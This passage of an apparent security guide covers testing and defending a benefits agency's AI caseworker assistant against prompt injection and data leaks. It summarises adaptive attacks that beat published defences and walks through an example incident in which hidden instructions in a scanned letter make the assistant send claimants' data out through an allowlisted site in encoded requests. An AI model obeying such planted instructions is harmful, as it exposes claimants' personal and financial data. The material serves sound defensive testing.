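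A patient insider can also exploit automatic updates to the baseline. If the baseline is the average of the last 30 days, someone who raises their daily file count by one each month can eventually push the baseline to 30 files a day. The agency can limit this by keeping an older baseline for comparison and by having a manager confirm that a caseworker's duties have changed before the software applies a higher average.

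An attacker who controls the assistant through a hostile letter is less able to imitate normal use, because they usually can't see the caseworker's habits. But the leak may need only one ordinary-looking request. Baselines are of little use against that, so the agency has to rely on labels, fixed rules and canaries.

### Monitoring the staff

The same log shows when each caseworker starts work, how many cases they finish and how often they ask for help. Managers may want to use it to judge performance. The agency should forbid this in writing and enforce the ban through access rights. Otherwise caseworkers have reason to avoid the assistant or to choose whatever purpose looks best, and both make the log less useful for security.

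False alarms put innocent people under suspicion as well as costing money. With the 35-file threshold, about 57 of the 200 caseworkers would be wrongly suspected at least once a year. The alarm screen can show a code and a role instead of a name until an analyst has checked for innocent explanations, such as covering for a sick colleague. A second person should approve revealing the name.

The name may also be misleading if prompt injection caused the suspicious request, so an analyst should first look at what was in the context before that request. If the labels show that the context included a letter from an outsider, the analyst should examine the letter before questioning the caseworker.

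Staff should know what the agency logs, how long it keeps the logs and who can read them. A dishonest employee will learn something from this too, but the agency can explain the monitoring without publishing its thresholds or the list of canaries.

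## Testing the defences and responding to a suspected leak

Before the caseworker assistant handles real files, the agency should attack a copy of it that contains only invented files. The copy needs the same model version, tools, rules and permissions as the real system, because leaks often come from how these interact. The testers also need their own server to stand in for the attacker's.

### Setting up the test

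Each trial should have its own synthetic claimant, with a name, address and bank account number that appear nowhere else. If one of those values reaches the testers' server, the testers can tell which attack leaked it.

The testers then list every route by which outsiders' text can enter and data can leave. Outsiders' text can reach this assistant in letters, emails, web pages, case notes, shared documents and stored memory. Data can leave through web searches, the government sites, name lookups, email drafts, links and images in answers, the log store, and any tools the provider runs. These six inputs and seven exits make 42 pairs to test.

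Testers should record traffic at the proxy, at a name server they control and at their own server, because the assistant's answers may not reveal a leak. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which participants succeeded 8,648 times, even though most scenarios counted an attack only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. Most successful attacks in the Silent Egress study also left a harmless-looking answer. A program can search the recorded traffic for each planted value, whole, in pieces and in common encodings. It should count blocked attempts separately from leaks.

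To see what each control adds, the testers run the attacks with all controls on, with all off, and then, for each control, with only that one off and with only that one on. Switching controls off one at a time can mislead when they overlap. If the allowlist and the search filter both stop an attack, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless. Testing eight controls takes 18 configurations, or 5,400 runs with 300 attacks each. At about 10 cents for a request with three tool calls, that costs about $540.

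Testers should also run ordinary tasks on the same configurations without an attack, because a control can prevent leaks by stopping the agent from doing its work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection. Two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

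### What 300 trials without a leak can show

If each attack has a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 300 trials produce no leaks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is 0.99%, or roughly 3/*n* for *n* trials. A single leak in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Even a 1% leak rate is not very reassuring, because someone who sent a hostile letter every working day for a year would have a 92% chance of causing at least one leak.

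The trials must also be independent. If the testers run ten attack wordings 30 times each, and each wording either always works or never does, they have in effect run ten trials, and the bound is 26%. Spreading 300 trials over all 42 pairs leaves about seven for each. Seven trials without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of 35% for that pair, so one exit could be very weak even if the overall figure is low.

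An average success rate also hides differences between attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by goal. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. An attacker who writes to the agency can also try repeatedly, so the agency should report success rates both per attempt and after repeated attempts.

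Rerunning a failed test until it passes gives a leaking system more chances to pass. A system with a true leak rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing one test of 300 trials, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. After a failure, the testers should fix the cause and write new attacks.

### When attackers adapt

The bound covers only attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who has studied a defence will write different ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their original tests. The new attacks, which used automated search, trained attack models and human contestants, got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

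Defences that restrict an agent's actions have held up better so far. One of these, Progent, checks each tool call against privilege rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) found that Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that an attack written to beat it did no better. The table compares fixed attacks with adapted ones. Models and tasks differ between studies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

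| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking text so the model can tell instructions from data | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT (limits tool calls, partly using a model's judgement) | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |
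| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |
| None beyond the model's training (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 11% | 81% | CAISI |

The Progent result is encouraging but limited, because Narisetty and colleagues used only one small model and one handwritten attack template. They leave open whether a stronger, optimised attack would succeed. Ma and colleagues got 7.7% of their attacks past Progent on a different model. They found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

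They also found that vague requests are the most vulnerable to attack. Against PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. A caseworker who types "deal with this letter" is making the riskier kind of request, so the test should include many like it.

The newest results, on much stronger models, come from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), in which 16 AI agents shared notes while they searched for an injection that worked. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, the target resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after 320. Weaker attackers got through in at most about 3% of scenarios after 150 attempts. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, resisted in only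 one scenario after 320 attempts.

Those tests favoured the attacker. Google's researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, the attacker received a score after every attempt, and its goals were harmless actions that a model is less likely to refuse. An attacker writing to a benefits agency gets no score, but can practise at home on the same model the agency rents. The Kimi result also matters to an agency that runs a downloaded model on tax data. Running the model itself keeps the data away from a provider, but the model may be much easier to hijack, so the agency needs the network rules even more.

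### What the public benchmarks cover

A supplier may offer a good benchmark score in place of a test. AgentDojo, the most widely used benchmark, is now too easy in its original form because its fixed attacks rarely work on leading models. When the Gray Swan contest ran, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Kurakin and colleagues report that even the attacks from that contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

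AgentDojo also leaves out instructions that persist in memory between sessions, as *Bad Memory* points out. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises current benchmarks because the agent can usually work out its next step from the user's request alone. In benefits work, the next step often depends on what the letter says.

The agency can still use the benchmarks' attacks as a starting point. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so it makes sense to start with attacks that beat the most robust models and adapt them to the agency's letters and tools. A supplier's score is useful only with the details that *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for, including the versions of the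 model and surrounding software, the permissions, and the share of ordinary tasks completed.

### An acceptance list for the caseworker assistant

The agency should fix its pass marks before the test, when nobody yet has a result to defend.

| Test | Pass mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IRS or FBI data sent to a service not cleared for it | None | Law |
| Identifiers in 1,000 requests for refusal letters | None | Design, since the five fields contain none |
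| Connections and name lookups to unlisted hosts | None reach the testers' server | Design |
| 300 varied attacks on each of the 42 pairs | No planted value leaves | Judgement |
| Two weeks of attacks by outside specialists who know the defences | No planted value leaves | Judgement |
| Ordinary tasks completed | At most 5 percentage points fewer than with controls off | Judgement |
| Legitimate requests blocked | At most 1%, or 40 a day | Judgement |
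| Test actions that appear in the audit log | All, within a day | Design |
| Time to cut outbound access | One minute from the order | Judgement |

Any failure in a table row based on law or design is a fault to fix, no matter how many trials succeeded. Agencies could reasonably differ on the rows based on judgement. For example, an agency that holds informants' names might want a bound of 0.1% for each pair, which takes about 3,000 trials instead of 300.

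The attacks on all the pairs take 12,600 runs and cost about $1,260. People can't write that many different attacks, so a model has to generate most of them. Ma and colleagues have published software that does this. The agency also needs a few hundred ordinary tasks in each condition. With 400 per condition and about 90% completed, chance alone can shift the measured difference in completion rates by four percentage points.

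The list has no pass mark for redacting free text because no detector in the published comparisons would meet a useful one. The assistant should send notes only to a service the agency has cleared to receive the unredacted file.

### When to test again

A pass applies only to the configuration that the agency tested. The agency needs to test again when it adopts a new model version, adds a connector, allowed host, data source or type of user, or changes the filter rules or the model's standing instructions. Changes to the instructions are easy to overlook, but in Rahman and Kim's tests, removing three words from them brought the leaks back.

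A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of web agents in which up to 86% of attacks partly succeeded. The agents often failed to finish the attacker's task because they weren't competent enough, and that protection disappears when the model improves.

A new model version needs the full test, but for a new host the agency can rerun only the attacks that use web exits and check whether the site forwards requests or lets strangers publish. Providers also make changes without the agency's involvement, so it is worth running 50 attacks every night. Each night's run would almost certainly detect a jump in the leak rate to 10%, but would have only a 39% chance of detecting a rate of 1%.

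### Responding to an alert

When an alert suggests that data has left, the order of the work matters.

1. **Cut outbound access.** This stops further loss and is easy to reverse. The connection to the log store should stay open, and the machine should keep running so that its memory survives.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The attacker may have copied the assistant's keys.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** The team copies the logs, the context, the suspicious document and the current settings to a place the assistant can't write to, and stops automatic deletion.
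4. **Establish what left and who received it.** The files the assistant read set the outer limit, and the recorded traffic narrows it.
5. **Notify** the people and authorities that law and contracts require.
6. **Repair the fault and retest** before reconnecting.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) notes that some organisations let an attack continue in an isolated environment to learn more about it. NIST warns that delaying containment can be dangerous, and a benefits agency has little reason to take that risk with claimants' data. NIST also advises checking other possible targets for signs of the same attack, because a team that doesn't may underestimate the incident.

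### One incident, from alert to notice

On a Monday, an administrator adds a housing charity's website to the allowlist. The entry covers the whole domain, including a function that fetches other web addresses, and nobody retests the defences. On Thursday, a caseworker opens a scanned letter that contains hidden instructions.

| Time | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10:14 | Blocks a web request containing a canary's Social Security number and cuts the assistant's outbound access | Software |
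| 10:15 | Cancels the assistant's keys | Software |
| 10:22 | Confirms that the alert isn't a drill and appoints an incident lead | Analyst |
| 10:40 | Copies the logs, letter and allowlist, and stops their deletion | Analyst |
| 12:30 | Approve access to the session's full text | Two officials |
| 15:00 | Completes the list of affected claimants | Incident lead |
| 16:00 | Reports the breach to the authorities | Privacy officer |
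| Friday 9:30 | Phones and writes to the claimants | Privacy officer |
| Friday 12:00 | Restores service with the previous week's allowlist, after a retest | Incident lead |

The log shows that the blocked request was the fourth to the charity's site in that session. The first three passed because the data in them was encoded. The assistant had read four files: the canary, two neighbours' files and the file of the claimant named on the letter. The full text of the requests shows that the neighbours' names, addresses and bank account numbers left the network.

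The charity's logs show that its site passed the data to a server that someone had rented a week earlier. The agency asks the hosting company to preserve its records and informs the police. It also checks every request made to the charity's site since Monday and searches the scanned post for the same hidden text. Two more letters contain it, but no caseworker has opened them.

Both neighbours need to know what information leaked and when, and that they should contact their banks. The agency can't assume the claimant named on the letter wrote it, so it asks the police before contacting that person. The 72-hour notice in the provider's contract doesn't apply, because the provider did nothing wrong.

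Assuming an eight-hour working day, the assistant is off for almost ten working hours, and caseworkers handle nearly 5,000 requests without it. Going back to the old allowlist keeps the interruption from lasting longer. An Australian government standard, *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, also calls for kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. The agency should rehearse the whole response with a planted canary before a real leak is suspected.

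### Too few reviewers

Several of these steps need people, and agencies have fewer available. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because staff and contract support had been cut (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would let AI agents run unattended only with minimal privileges, a good risk-management framework, an analysis of the networks and a buffer zone around them. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

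*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and four other security agencies, recommends human approval where mistakes are costly, and gives outbound network traffic as an example. If the caseworker assistant makes 600 web lookups a day and each approval takes a minute, the approvals would take ten hours a day. Rojas is right that an agency can't staff this, and tired reviewers would probably miss the hostile requests anyway. It is more practical for a person to approve each destination once and for software to enforce the list.

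Software can also take the urgent steps in an incident, provided that the response is proportionate to the strength of the evidence. A canary's number in an outgoing request is strong evidence, so cutting off the whole assistant is reasonable, even though a false alarm would block about 500 requests an hour. An unusual number of file reads is weak evidence and produces dozens of false alarms a day, so the software should pause at most one session in response. NIST supports automatic containment but wants incident handlers to also be able to act manually.

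Software can copy logs, search for related sessions and draft the notice. People should decide whether to open the full text, whom to notify and when to reconnect, because these decisions affect claimants' rights and are hard to undo. In the incident above, making them took an analyst, an incident lead, a privacy officer and two approving officials parts of two days. An agency that can't fill those five roles at short notice should not give the assistant live web access.
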